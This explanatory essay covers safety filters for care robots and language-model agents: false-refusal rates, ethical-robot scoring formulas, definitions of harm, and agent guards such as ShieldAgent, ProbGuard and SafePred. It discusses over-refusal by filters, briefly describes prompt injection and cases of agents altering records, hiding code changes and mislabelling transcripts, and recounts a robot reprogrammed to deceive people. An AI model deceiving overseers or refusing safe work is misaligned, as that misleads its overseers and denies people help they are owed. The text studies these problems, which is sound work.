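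Catching the last hazard can add the most false refusals. If the filter accepted cell C, it would miss one hazard in ten, but its false refusals would fall from 20% to 5%.

The bound is better for comparing latents than for predicting how often a particular filter will refuse, because a working filter can make different decisions within a cell and the overlap depends on how finely the latents are divided. For one latent in the study, using 200 groups instead of 100 cut the overlap from about 96% to 85%.

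Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block sits somewhere in the maze, and only the camera can detect it. When the filter refuses a push, the ball brakes. The first design trains a classifier on the planner's existing latent. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, much smaller encoder to recognise hazards. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

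| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's latent had lost the information about the block's position. The team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. Because of the missing information, the first filter treated both scenes the same way in every pair. It refused both pushes in 484 pairs, which blocked a safe push each time, and accepted both in 116, which let a hazardous one through. The filter stayed within its overall limit of about 2%, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

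Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, partly because they left the ball stranded in more than 60% of the episodes where it could have reached its goal.

A poor latent adds few false refusals when a filter is lenient. With an allowed miss rate of 20%, all three designs refused about 4% of safe actions. At 0.2%, the filter using the separate encoder refused 28%, and the filter using the planner's latent refused 67%. These figures come from one maze and one world model, so a different task could change the ranking. But they suggest that engineers can sometimes reduce false refusals by giving the filter better information, without missing more hazards.

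### Ten hazards in ten thousand actions

In the maze data, 16.8% of actions were hazardous because the ball was moving at random in a tight space. A reasonably competent robot will propose far fewer hazardous actions, which changes how to interpret a false refusal rate.

Suppose a care robot proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are hazardous. Its filter catches all 10 and refuses 5% of the safe ones:

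9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 needless interventions

500 / (500 + 10) ≈ 98%

About 98% of the interventions are needless, even though the filter allows 95% of safe actions and blocks every hazardous one. If the robot chooses an action twice a second, it stops needlessly about once every ten seconds. The false refusal rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.1% for even half of the interventions to be necessary.

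As the proposer improves, the share of the filter's interventions that are needless rises, even if the filter itself doesn't change. If engineers improve the robot's controller until only 1 action in 10,000 is hazardous, that share rises to 99.8%.

Tests with many hazards can therefore understate the share of interventions that are needless. On the maze data, about 45% of the interventions by the separate encoder's filter would be needless. With the same error rates but only 10 hazards in 10,000 actions, over 99% would be. The caregiving robot that Zapata and colleagues built would probably also have a larger share of false alarms in ordinary use. About a third of its test runs contained a real danger, and a ball in front of the couch is less common than that in most homes.

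### Filters that people switch off

Someone who lives with the care robot sees fifty pointless stops for every useful one. They may well decide the filter is broken and switch it off, which also removes the protection against the ten real hazards.

A stricter filter can be less safe than a lenient one if people switch it off too often. In the maze study, the separate encoder's filter refused 16% of safe actions when it was set to miss 2% of hazards, and 4% when it was set to miss 20%. If people always leave the lenient filter on, it stops 80% of hazards. If they switch the strict one off a quarter of the time, it stops only 73.5% (98% × 0.75). The strict filter stops fewer hazards than the lenient one once people switch it off more than about 18% of the time, assuming that hazards are equally common whether it is on or off.

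If a designer removes the switch, the person has to put up with the refusals. *Beyond Omakase* (2025) reports that guide robots for blind people can stop even when there is a usable path, because the planner enlarges the forbidden zones around pedestrians until they block every route. The paper explores giving users more control over the robot.

### Care that never arrives

A refusal can also deprive someone of help. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that pulls a sleeve over a person's arm. The armhole is small, so the robot has to work very close to the arm. If "safe" means no contact, the planner may find no acceptable movement, leaving the person half-dressed.

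The researchers changed the rule so that a movement is safe if it avoids contact or if any impact would be gentle enough. The limit on impact depends on the masses of the robot and the arm and on the difference between their speeds, so the robot can touch the arm if the two move together. MIT's *Getting dressed with help from robots* reports that this let the robot finish the task sooner. Predicting the arm's movement better wouldn't have helped as much, because the original rule prohibited contact, which is almost unavoidable when dressing someone.

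Refusals can also cause injuries directly, such as when a care robot freezes while supporting someone. In the example with 10,000 actions, suppose each needless stop has a 2% chance of causing an injury as bad as the ones the filter prevents. The 500 needless stops would then cause 10 injuries, as many as the filter could prevent. A filter that intervenes this often needs a fallback that causes injuries in far fewer than 2% of stops.

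### When the harm is irreversible

The strongest reason to accept many needless stops is that people can usually recover from a delay but not from a death. After waiting five seconds, the robot can look again and propose the same action with better information, but it can't undo spilling boiling water on someone.

Calling a stop "needless" is also a judgement made in hindsight. When the filter intervenes in the example, the proposed action has about a 2% chance (10 in 510) of being hazardous, which is twenty times the average for all the robot's actions. A 2% chance of killing someone easily justifies stopping for five seconds, even though 98% of such stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. On these numbers, stopping is worthwhile if the harm is more than about fifty times as bad as the interruption. A broken hip is certainly that bad, though a little tea spilled on the carpet might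 not be.

A long record of false alarms is also only weak evidence that a rare hazard doesn't exist. If 1 action in 10,000 were lethal, the chance of seeing no lethal actions in the first 5,000 would still be 61%. By then the filter would have intervened needlessly about 250 times, which would understandably annoy its owner.

A sensible filter could therefore be strict about irreversible harm and lenient about harm that people can easily fix. It could also choose less disruptive interventions, such as slowing down on the planned path, as Römer and colleagues' robot arm did.

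The argument for caution is weaker when refusing to act can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a robot is taking an inhaler to someone having an asthma attack, and a child is playing in the hallway. The robot could injure the child if it hurries, but the person waiting for the inhaler could die if it stops. A filter that only prohibits collisions will stop the robot, because its rule doesn't account for the asthma attack.

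## Who decides what counts as harm

A rule that took the asthma attack into account would have to compare a late inhaler with an injured child. Somebody has to choose how to compare them, and that choice usually becomes a few numbers in the software. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) gives the numbers for a robot that had to weigh a person's safety, the person's orders and its own safety, so readers can work out what the robot would do in cases that were never tested.

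### Asimov's laws as a formula

The robot was a forerunner of the one that Bremner and colleagues verified, and the tests were much the same. They used two NAO humanoids and two locations, A and B, one of which was dangerous. The proxy human could say "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", and the robot's speech recognition turned the words into an order.

About once a second, the robot simulated up to five options. It could walk to either table or to one of three points on the human's predicted path. Both robots stopped when they came within half a metre of each other, so standing on the path would block the human.

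The simulation predicted how far the human would end up from the dangerous table. If that distance is *d* metres, the human's safety is

1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

This formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. It gives 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. The same formula gives the robot's own safety. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

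An obedience term is 1 if the option carries out the human's order, −1 if it disregards the order, and 0 if the human hasn't given one. The score for each option then depends on whether the human would be safe:

| Human's safety | Score |
|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | Robot's safety + 0.75 × obedience |
| 0.75 or below | Human's safety |

The team ran four experiments with the same code, changing only the robots' goals, the orders and which table was dangerous. The scores below follow from the formula:

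| Situation | What the robot did | Its score | Score of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's goal is the dangerous table | Went to the safe table | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Human orders robot to the dangerous table | Obeyed | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Human walks toward danger | Stopped the human | Up to 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Human walks toward danger after ordering robot to the other table | Stopped the human, then obeyed | Up to 0.25 | 0.08 |

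In the last experiment, a person gave the robot an order, and the robot disobeyed it to protect that person, as Asimov's laws require. This result only makes sense if the formula multiplies the obedience term by 0.75. If it subtracted 0.75 instead, a rescue that disregarded an order could score no more than −0.75, and the robot would have let the person reach the dangerous table.

But even with the multiplication, the formula doesn't always put the human first. Suppose the human is heading for a spot 30 centimetres from the hazard. Their safety there would be 0.62, which counts as danger. A rescue that disregards an order scores at most 0.25, so the robot follows the order instead of rescuing them. The same happens at any distance between about 14 and 36 centimetres.

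This happens because the two lines of the formula use different scales. A rescue loses 0.75 for disobedience, while an option that leaves the human in danger loses nothing for it. This didn't show up in the experiments because the human either headed all the way to the dangerous table or stood well away from it.

An earlier version of the work, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), avoids the problem. If the human has given an order or is in danger, the score measures only the human's safety, so rescuing the human always scores higher than leaving them in danger. The robot still obeys orders, because the software doesn't change the robot's current goal when all the options score the same.

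The two versions also differ on when the robot should change its plan. In the published one, the best option has to beat the next best by at least 0.2, but the rescue in the fourth experiment could beat obeying the order by at most 0.17. The earlier version compares the best option with the worst, which would have allowed the rescue. These details determine whether the robot saves someone, and few people would notice them in a list of ethical principles.

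### Changing one line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) then showed what happens if somebody changes the scoring on purpose. Their NAOs played a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. The arena had two buttons on the floor, and only the robot helper was told which was correct. The human picked one more or less at random and walked toward it.

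The helper could do nothing, go to either button or point at either button. It predicted the result of each option, assuming that the human would go wherever it pointed. The scoring used the same sigmoid, with the wrong button as the hazard. The team then changed the one line that combined the scores:

| What the robot maximises | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
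|---|---|---|
| Human's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the human switches |
| Its own score | Goes to the correct button and blocks the human | Goes to the correct button and lets the human lose |
| Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button, and the human switches | Does nothing |

All three robots had the same simulator and the same model of the human. The aggressive one could mislead the human only because it correctly predicted that the human would trust it. A more accurate model of people would make the helpful robot more helpful, but would also make the aggressive one better at hurting people.

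Keeping predictions separate from values makes a rule easier to check and replace, but an attacker also has very little to find and change. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this makes explicitly ethical robots "uniquely vulnerable", because a few rules control so much of what they do.

That goes a little too far. A shield or a predictive safety filter also has a rule that somebody could reverse, even though nobody calls that rule ethical. The added danger comes mostly from the model of the person, which an attacker could use to deceive the person as well as to collide with them.

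Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways a robot's values could go wrong. A manufacturer could build in subtle unethical behaviour to make money from vulnerable users, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. A user or support engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Or someone could hack a whole fleet of driverless cars.

Encryption would help against hackers, and so would making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server. But neither would stop a manufacturer that wrote bad rules or an attacker who stole the keys. The researchers therefore argue that engineering can't solve the problem without regulation and legislation, and that responsibility has to stay with people.

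The 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* advocates ethical robots as long as there is governance backed by law. The 2018 version expresses doubt that even strong governance would be enough for safety-critical robots. But leaving out ethical rules also has risks, because a driverless car without them will still injure people in some situations.

### Four measures of the same harm

Well-meaning engineers can also get bad results, because there are several reasonable ways to measure harm. Suppose a shelf is about to fall on Ann, which would be a harm of 6 on some scale. A robot can stand still, or push the shelf so that it hits both Ann and Ben less hard, a harm of 4 to each.

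| Measure | Stand still | Push the shelf | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome for anyone | 6 | 4 | Push |
| Sum of harms | 6 | 8 | Stand still |
| Strict priority, Ann first | 6 to Ann | 4 to Ann | Push |
| Harm compared with standing still | 0 | 4 to Ben | Stand still |

The predictions are the same in every row. If Ben came first in the order of priority, that row would also favour standing still.

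Judging an option by its worst outcome protects whoever is worst off but ignores everyone else. This is why an early version of the engine that Dennis and colleagues checked gave saving one of two people the same score as saving neither.

Adding up the harms takes everybody into account, and weights can make some harms matter more than others. But relying on the sum can put the wrong person first for a trivial reason. In the 2016 work, Vanderelst and Winfield sent two proxy humans toward two dangerous tables at different speeds. They expected a sensible robot to save the one closer to danger first and then try to save the other. Their robot instead went to the slower one, who was further from danger.

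The researchers hadn't foreseen this. The robot was maximising the total safety it could achieve with a single action, and it could stop the slower human further from the hazard. On their curve, stopping someone 60 centimetres away scores 0.97 and stopping someone a metre away scores 0.999. A difference of 0.03 could therefore determine who gets rescued, even though either person would be perfectly safe once the robot stopped them.

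Strict priority avoids such trades between different kinds of harm and is comparatively easy to check. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that many ethical theories rank options, so a designer can often verify that the program chooses the "least worst" one. But as with the precedence order that Dennis and colleagues used, a tiny difference in the top category outweighs a huge difference in a lower one.

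Some designers avoid committing to a single ethical theory. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes hybrid ethical reasoning agents (HERA), which represent the principles of several theories as logical formulas. A robot built this way could at least detect that the theories disagree and ask a person what to do, though it may not have time to ask in an emergency such as a falling shelf.

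### Harm compared with what?

The last row of the shelf table compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this comparison into a formula and illustrated it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, so a program that compares only outcomes would rate them equally. But half of the people treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated, whereas treatment 1 kills no one.

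Richens and colleagues therefore define the harm of an action as the average of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility),

where utility measures how well things turn out for the person. The default action here is no treatment. The maximum with zero means that benefits to some patients don't cancel harm to others. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.1.

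A decision-maker can then maximise utility − λ × harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trial data, a lower dose reduced this kind of harm by 90% and the drug's average effect by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. Under mild assumptions, there is always a possible change in conditions that would make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the program retrains in the new conditions. Avoiding this requires a causal model, because harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

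A consequence engine already has something similar, since it can simulate the default action from the same starting point. But its designer still has to choose the default. If the default is "stand still", a robot that lets someone walk into a hole causes no harm under the harm formula, because the person would have fallen anyway. The formula therefore leaves out the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law, and any reason to rescue the person has to come from the utility term. The original 0-to-10 danger table rates that fall a 10 whether or not the robot caused it.

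In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and some alternative would have left them better off. A waiter who gets no tip may be harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people disagree about.

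The verdict also depends on which options the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer's rule allows ten seconds for the driver, Bob, to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. If the only other option was a worse crash, the manufacturer can say that the harm was justified. Bob says that he would have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as an option and assumes he is right, the verdict against the car is stronger.

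Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who follows the default treatment can never cause harm, even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and takes too much computation for all but simple models. Computation matters little for a robot with two or three options, but the choice of default can change what the robot does.

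### A refusal to wash

Suppose a woman with dementia lives in a care home where a robot helps residents wash. She hasn't washed for several days and her skin is getting sore. The robot offers to help and she says no. It can leave her alone or try to wash her anyway.

To compare the definitions, suppose everyone accepts these made-up predictions, with 1 as the best outcome for her and 0 as the worst:

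| Option | What happens | Outcome for her |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | She is calm but sore | 0.6 |
| Wash her anyway, 80% chance | She settles and is clean and comfortable | 0.8 |
| Wash her anyway, 20% chance | She panics and gets hurt | 0.1 |

Washing her has a slightly higher average, 0.66 against 0.6. Now suppose the robot has to choose the option that causes less harm.

If the default action is to leave her alone, then leaving her alone causes no harm under the definition from Richens and colleagues. Washing her has a harm of 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.10, so the robot leaves her alone.

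Under the definition from Beckers and colleagues, let the default level be 0.75, on the grounds that a resident is entitled to be reasonably clean and comfortable. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends that definition to amounts. It takes the default level or the outcome of the alternative, whichever is lower, and subtracts the actual outcome. Averaged over the two possibilities, the results are:

leaving her alone: 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 0.12

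washing her anyway: 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.10

The robot now washes her, even though it made the same predictions and its designers agreed on how good each outcome would be for her.

Both verdicts change with the choice of default. If the default level is 0.7 instead of 0.75, the harm of leaving her alone falls to 0.08, so the robot leaves her alone. Under the other definition, the verdict reverses if the care plan includes a wash today and the designers make that the default action, because leaving her alone then has a harm of 0.16 and washing her has none.

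These calculations also give the good outcome the same value whether or not she agreed to it. If being washed against her will lowers that value from 0.8 to 0.65, both original calculations favour leaving her alone. Under the second definition, the harm of leaving her alone drops to 0.04, while the harm of washing her stays at 0.10. People who think they disagree about harm may be disagreeing about how much her refusal matters.

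The robot should also have more than two options. It could come back after lunch, when there might be a 70% chance that she agrees. The outcome scores 0.8 if she agrees and about 0.6 if she doesn't. The average is 0.74, which is better than the average for washing her now, and coming back later is never worse than leaving her alone. An engine that tests only "wash" and "leave" can't find this option, however well it measures harm.

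### Protection and autonomy

There is a serious case for protecting her from the results of her refusal. She may not remember when she last washed or understand that her sore skin could become infected. A few weeks ago, she might have said she would want help in this situation. If the robot accepted every refusal, its log would show that it respected her wishes every day, even while her skin got worse. This can become a form of neglect, particularly if the care home saves time whenever she refuses.

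One argument for autonomy is that it is her body. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't mean she can't make any decisions, and many people without dementia would refuse to let a machine undress them. Bremner and colleagues list free will, privacy and dignity alongside safety as values that matter for robots in homes and healthcare, and a robot that counts only physical injury as harm doesn't account for the first three.

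Her refusal is also evidence that the robot's predictions may be wrong. She may be cold, or her shoulder may hurt when someone lifts her arm, and the world model may contain neither fact. A good carer would ask about such reasons, which a robot misses if it treats "no" only as an obstacle. If the robot lowers its estimate of the probability that she will settle from 80% to 70%, the average outcome of washing her falls from 0.66 to 0.59, which is worse than leaving her alone.

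One compromise comes from Michael and Susan Anderson's work on robots that remind patients to take medicine. As Vanderelst and Winfield describe it in their 2016 paper, the robot accepts a refusal if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below set thresholds, and otherwise keeps reminding the patient. A health worker or a database supplies the estimates of benefit and harm. The robot might give up after one reminder about a vitamin tablet but would keep reminding a patient to take insulin.

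That rule covers how long to keep reminding someone, but washing someone can involve holding them. A benefit above the threshold doesn't by itself permit the robot to use force. The Andersons also propose four duties for such robots: respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and distribute resources fairly. They would let the order of these duties change from case to case, which is more sensible than a fixed order, but someone still has to decide when it changes.

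For an ordinary missed wash, the robot should stop when she refuses, offer again later and tell a human carer if the problem continues. A day's delay does little damage, while a struggle could injure her and make her afraid of the next wash. The case for waiting gets weaker as the days pass. If her skin becomes infected, somebody has to consider overriding her refusal, and that should be a person who can examine her, talk to her and answer for the decision afterward.

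### Who should choose

Engineers already make many of these choices, often without presenting them as moral ones. In the NAO formula, the 0.75 sets who counts as being in danger, and the arbitrary 0.25 sets how close that is. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) describes the earlier rescue robot as an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow whatever harm rules its designers hard-coded. Engineers should check that a formula does what it is supposed to do, but their technical skill gives them no special authority to decide whether a stranger has to be washed.

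Ethicists can help by finding cases in which a rule produces a result its designers would reject. Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper about the rescue robot, and she agreed that it was ethical in a limited sense. The robot could consider consequences, which nearly every moral theory treats as relevant, but this didn't show that it could choose the right action overall. But ethicists disagree with each other, and care home residents haven't chosen them as representatives.

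Regulators have more authority and can set minimum rules for every manufacturer. ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, mainly concerns physical hazards. Vanderelst and Winfield cite BS 8611, a British standard that guides the ethical design and use of robots, as a way to push manufacturers in the right direction. Such general standards can require a company to consider dignity, but they can't determine whether this woman's refusal today should stand.

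In the 2025 talk, Winfield distinguished robot ethics, which governs the people who make and use robots, from machine ethics, which governs the robots' own decisions. Winfield considers robot ethics much more urgent, partly because care robots and smart toys are developing quickly while machine ethics is still basic research. On this view, a care home needs rules about who may change a robot's settings and who must answer its calls long before the home needs a robot that can weigh harms by itself.

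In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults, including those with dementia, can make their own decisions unless someone establishes otherwise. Capacity depends on the decision and the time, so a person with dementia may be able to refuse a wash even if she can't manage her money. An unwise choice isn't enough to prove that she lacks capacity. If she does lack it, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests, consider her past and present wishes, and look for a less restrictive option.

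To satisfy those requirements, a robot needs information about what she used to want, which it can't get by looking up "dementia" in a database. She is the best source, ideally while she can still explain her wishes. She might say that she hates showers but likes a warm bath in the evening, or that only women may help her. If she can no longer explain, a relative or legal representative may know. But relatives can have interests of their own, and a worried son might put her cleanliness and safety ahead of her wishes.

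In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield listed the option of different ethical settings for different users as an advantage of their design. Two years later, they recommended that robots have no user-adjustable ethics, because someone could choose settings that make the robot dangerous. Fixed settings protect the woman from a careless or malicious user, but they also prevent her from having a robot that follows her own values.

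Under a reasonable division of responsibility, she could choose when the robot offers a wash, how often it asks again, who may be in the room and whom it calls if she keeps refusing, but neither she nor her son could turn off the rule against using force. Regulators would set that rule, engineers would verify that no combination of settings lets the robot break it, and the care home would have to provide someone to answer the robot's calls. The proposals for guaranteed safe AI need a similar division, since somebody has to write the specification that their verifiers check against.

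People will still make mistakes with such a system, so the woman in the care home and her family need a way to challenge them. Bremner and colleagues argue that the records of a robot's ethical decisions should be open to outside scrutiny. They criticize makers of partly automated vehicles for letting only their own experts see similar data, and think openness matters more than a company's fear of liability. The care home's records would also contain intimate details about the woman, so she or her representative should have a say in who reads them.

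## Predicting consequences for language-model agents

Suppose the care home also uses a language-model agent in its office to read files and web pages, type commands and send emails. The manager asks it to copy 300 medication records into a new system and delete the old ones. A mistake could leave a nurse without a resident's medication list, and a physics simulator can't predict such a mistake.

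### What changes in an office

Winfield's e-puck chose between thirty places to drive, whereas a language model can write any command. A single wrong character can make a harmless command destructive. A guard can't test every possible command in advance, so it judges the one the agent proposes. If it rejects that command, it usually asks for another.

The harms are also harder to define than a fall into a hole. The agent could lose data, send a resident's records to the wrong person or deceive people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Such deception also damages the evidence people would use to discover it.

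Some harms appear much later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The project works, but other software that needed the old version breaks. A check of only the current step would probably approve the change because it fixes the immediate problem.

People and other programs react to what the agent does, and some of them may be hostile. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. The world model then has to predict an environment that the attacker has arranged to mislead the agent.

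Stopping isn't always safe either. If the agent halts after deleting a record but before the new system has saved the copy, the record is gone. Software has an advantage over a sitting room because engineers can often try a command on a copy of the system or undo it afterwards, though they can't undo an email that someone has read.

### Matching an action against rules

Some guards check actions without predicting their results. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) introduces one for agents that use websites. Unlike the shields in reinforcement learning, this guard doesn't compute which states are safe.

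Before the agent starts, the language model GPT-4o reads policy documents, such as a company handbook, and turns them into rules in temporal logic. Each rule consists of statements that are true or false, such as "the user has confirmed the deletion". GPT-4o then splits up vague rules and merges duplicates, and human experts can correct the result. The software groups the rules by the type of action they cover.

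When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. It searches the current page and the agent's history to find out which statements are true, then checks each rule with code.

Some of the extracted rules are wrong or unimportant, so each has a learned weight. ShieldAgent gives each option, acting or not acting, a probability proportional to exp(the total weight of the rules it satisfies). It allows the action if

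P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε,

where the user chooses ε. Suppose a deletion breaks one rule with a weight of 2, and not deleting breaks none. The two probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76, so a guard with ε = −0.1 blocks the deletion. If the rule's weight were only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and the deletion would go ahead.

In tests on recorded runs, including many in which attackers had manipulated the agent, ShieldAgent gave the right verdict about 91% of the time and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. It was less effective at guarding a working agent. On GitLab, a website for software projects, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 23% to 51%.

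Rule matching can also approve a harmful action that breaks no rule. In the care home example, the manager has confirmed the deletion, but the new system has silently rejected 40 of the 300 records. If the only rule is to get confirmation, the guard lets the agent delete the last copies of those 40 records.

### Predicting from the agent's habits

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, uses probabilistic model checking to predict what an agent will do from what it has done before. In one example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

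An expert chooses a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The team then runs the agent 30 times on each task and counts how often it moves from one combination of facts to another. These counts give the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. For household tasks, the software adds one to the count of every possible move, so moves that never happened in the 30 runs still have some probability.

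Here is an invented chain. With the stove on, the agent turns it off 70% of the time, which ends the task, and walks out 30% of the time. Once outside, it comes back in time 60% of the time and stays out too long 40% of the time. If *k* is the chance of an eventual violation from the kitchen and *a* is the chance from outside,

*k* = 0.3*a*

*a* = 0.4 + 0.6*k*

The solution is *k* ≈ 0.15 and *a* ≈ 0.49, so the chance of staying safe is 85% in the kitchen and 51% outside. A guard that requires 90% intervenes as soon as the stove is on. One that requires 70% waits until the agent leaves, and one that requires 50% doesn't intervene before the violation.

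A shield would classify the kitchen as completely safe, because the agent *could* turn the stove off. ProbGuard assumes the agent will behave as it usually does, which is more realistic if the agent is forgetful. But its model describes one agent's habits, and the counts go out of date if developers update the agent. ProbGuard also evaluates the current situation, whereas a consequence engine compares the results of different actions.

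Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it in simulated homes with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The guard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it think again:

| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

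The strictest guard prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but about 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a finished task. Many of those would have gone well without the guard. The warning preserved most of the completed tasks but allowed more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping did.

The team also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, where it gave advance warning of the violation in all seven scenarios. With a 30% threshold it raised no false alarms on the safe drives, but with a 50% threshold it flagged three-quarters of them.

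A formal guarantee for the household models would have required at least 530 runs for each task instead of 30. Even then, the guarantee would cover errors in the counts but not an expert's failure to include an important fact. For the office agent, someone would have to think of including facts like "the new system has accepted this record". Wang, Poskitt and colleagues haven't tested ProbGuard on office work.

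### Asking a language model what will happen

SafePred, the system that Chen, Liao and colleagues built, uses a language model as the world model. It guards agents that operate a computer through its screen:

1. A language model extracts safety policies from documents and adds a general policy against drifting away from the task.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The predictor receives a description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and the policies. It writes down how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
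4. The predictor lists any policies that the predicted results would violate, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is low enough, the action runs. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and a revised plan, then tries again.

A good forecast for the care home would be that the deletion will leave 40 residents with no medication record. The agent would then revise its plan to compare the two systems first.

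SafePred uses a general judgement about the long term instead of simulating each later step. Chen, Liao and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable because a page can change or an attacker can intervene at any point. The loop has a maximum number of attempts, but the published algorithm doesn't specify what happens when they run out.

The SafePred tests used a GPT-4o agent on two sets of tasks. OS-Harm covers ordinary computer work, including tasks where the agent may cause harm by mistake, and WASP tests agents against prompt injection. HarmonyGuard checks actions without predicting their later effects.

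| Guard | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: finished | WASP: followed policy | WASP: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, as JEPA-Shield did for parking, but the evidence that prediction caused the improvement is weaker. The percentages imply that OS-Harm had 100 tasks and WASP had 84, so SafePred followed policy on six more tasks than HarmonyGuard in OS-Harm and four more in WASP. On the tasks with delayed risks, where prediction should matter most, compliance rose from 93% to 100%, a difference of about three tasks. These compliance results also depend on a language model's judgment of whether each run followed the policy.

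Weaker predictors caused a familiar problem. Smaller models without extra training often classed reasonable exploration as high-risk, so they refused too much.

### Compared with the consequence engine

| | Consequence engine | ShieldAgent | ProbGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the world model comes from | Engineers program a simulator | It has none | Counts from 30 runs per task | A language model's training |
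| How far it looks | 10 seconds | Present and past only | Any later violation | Next screen, plus a general long-term forecast |
| Who writes the rule | The robot's designers | Policy authors, with GPT-4o translating | Experts who define "unsafe" | Policy authors, with a language model translating |
| What follows a refusal | Controller picks from the remaining actions | Agent gets an explanation and can adjust | Agent stops or gets a warning | Agent gets a new plan and tries again |

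Winfield's team could read the simulator's code to see why it predicted a fall. SafePred's forecast comes with a written explanation, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the forecast. SafePred can forecast consequences that nobody programmed, such as how deleting a log would affect next year's audit.

### Whether the forecasts are doing the work

Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts like SafePred's on four newer agents, both as optional advice and as grounds for blocking an action. These are the average scores out of 100 for office-style tasks:

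| Agent | Safety, no guard | Safety, blocking | Completion, no guard | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer in these tasks, but two completed noticeably less. In simulated homes, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for the Gemini agent but fell for the other three. Optional forecasts made two of the four office agents slightly less safe. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) in the office tasks.

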